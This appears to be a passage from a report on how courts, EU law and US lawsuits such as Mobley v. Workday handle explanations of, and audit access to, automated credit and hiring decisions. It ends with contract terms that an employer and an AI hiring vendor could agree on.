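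A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to reveal the factors and weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU (2023) rejected that division of labour and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank nearly always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it generally would not have the information. They left the German court to decide whether national law permitted the scoring.

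The same reasoning could apply to a hiring tool if the employer never reads the applications below the cut-off. But the ruling concerned a credit agency that was responsible for its own data processing. A hiring vendor that processes applicants' data only on an employer's instructions may not have the same duty to explain, in which case the employer probably would.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" in terms the person can understand, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. For a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test measures. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had shown the woman it assessed, it had to explain the difference.

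The judges also ruled out Austria's general exemption for trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. This procedure helps individual applicants, but it does not entitle them or an auditor to the selection records for everyone else.

The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for public authorities. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the vendors, to give these authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data when they need it for their work. Authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. For some tools, including products that a company builds on its own general-purpose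 model, the Commission's AI Office can also inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and appoint independent auditors.

Recruitment tools count as high-risk, but the duties for them have not started. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Once the duties apply, vendors will have to keep the logs their systems generate if they control those logs, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, under the European Commission's *Article 26*.

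The amending regulation, which the European Union calls the Digital Omnibus, also lets vendors and deploying organisations process sensitive data such as race or health to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must also deny other parties access to the data, which could exclude an outside auditor. The auditor might then have to write the analysis and let the organisation run it.

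### What US law can compel

American applicants mostly depend on lawsuits, in which a court can order each side to hand over evidence. The most closely watched is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

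No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone. The main rulings so far have been about whether the claims can go ahead and who can join them:

- In 2024, the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. This was the ruling that *Pramana* described as extending liability, but it did not establish that Workday was liable.
- In May 2025, she provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together. More than 15,000 people have since joined.
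- In June 2026, she refused to dismiss the claims under California law, because Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis at that stage, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class action the applicants are seeking. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which contain Workday's arguments, not the court's findings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It says two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

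In the filings, Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the great majority of the 15,000. According to Workday, the data the applicants obtained does not include ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

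That last point shows how little a rejected applicant can observe. The features may still have had an effect, because rejection rates could differ between the two sets of employers. Comparing those rates would require decision logs. Testing the age claim would also require the ages of the younger applicants, not just those of the people who joined the suit.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, the age claims would have to continue as individual suits, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Each applicant might then need the configuration of every employer that turned them down.

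*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a suit against another vendor, tests whether a company that scores applicants has the duties of a credit-reporting agency (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see the file such an agency holds about them and dispute errors. It also requires employers to give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. If the claim succeeds, applicants could check, without first proving discrimination, whether a tool had their work history right, but they would still not learn what the employer had asked the tool to select for.

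State rules add some duties for employers but give outside auditors little access. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which at least preserves evidence for a later case. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to give notice of its use. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish ratios but not their configuration.

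### Between the vendor and its customer

Suppose a 52-year-old applicant asks the warehouse company why it rejected him. The company says that the software scored him 64 and the cut-off was 70. The vendor says that the company wrote the prompt and chose the cut-off. Both answers are true, but neither explains why he scored 64. The company cannot see how the model used the words "young, fast-moving team" in its prompt, and the vendor may never have tested that wording, because it checked the product with its own default prompt.

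Vendors and customers can each wrongly hold the other responsible. Workday and SCHUFA both argued that their customers made the decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to such customers, describes a common belief among them that compliance with the AI Act is "the vendor's job".

The Digital Omnibus closes part of this gap. A vendor that builds a high-risk tool on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company covering information and technical access. If an organisation turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a chatbot to screen applicants, it can become the legal provider. The original supplier must then share documentation and known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly said its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that buys a finished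 hiring tool must negotiate most of this itself.

| Contract term | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor logs every score with the model version, prompt, filters and cut-off, and keeps the logs for an agreed period | Calculating selection rates and replaying live cases |
| The vendor gives notice of changes and keeps the old version running for a time | Repeating the tests before a change takes effect |
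| The vendor discloses the target variable, sources of training data, defaults and hidden instructions | Completing the objective record |
| The customer gets a test copy that runs with its own settings | Testing paired applications and changed prompts without affecting real applicants |
| The software can let a random sample of removed cases through | Estimating how many suitable people the tool misses |
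| An independent auditor may examine the model under a duty of confidentiality, and the vendor cannot veto the findings | Investigating a result that the settings do not explain |
| The vendor helps to answer applicants, courts and regulators by a fixed deadline | Explaining an individual decision |

The contract should also specify who tests what. The vendor can reasonably test its defaults, but the customer should test its own configuration before launch and after every change. In return, the vendor needs to know which settings its customers use and how the people they hired did in the job. A vendor's promise to pay the customer's legal costs does not replace these terms, because it gives neither party evidence about the tool.

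A small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Large employers and public agencies have more bargaining power, particularly before they sign. Barcelona Activa, for example, could have made search logs a condition of buying its platform.
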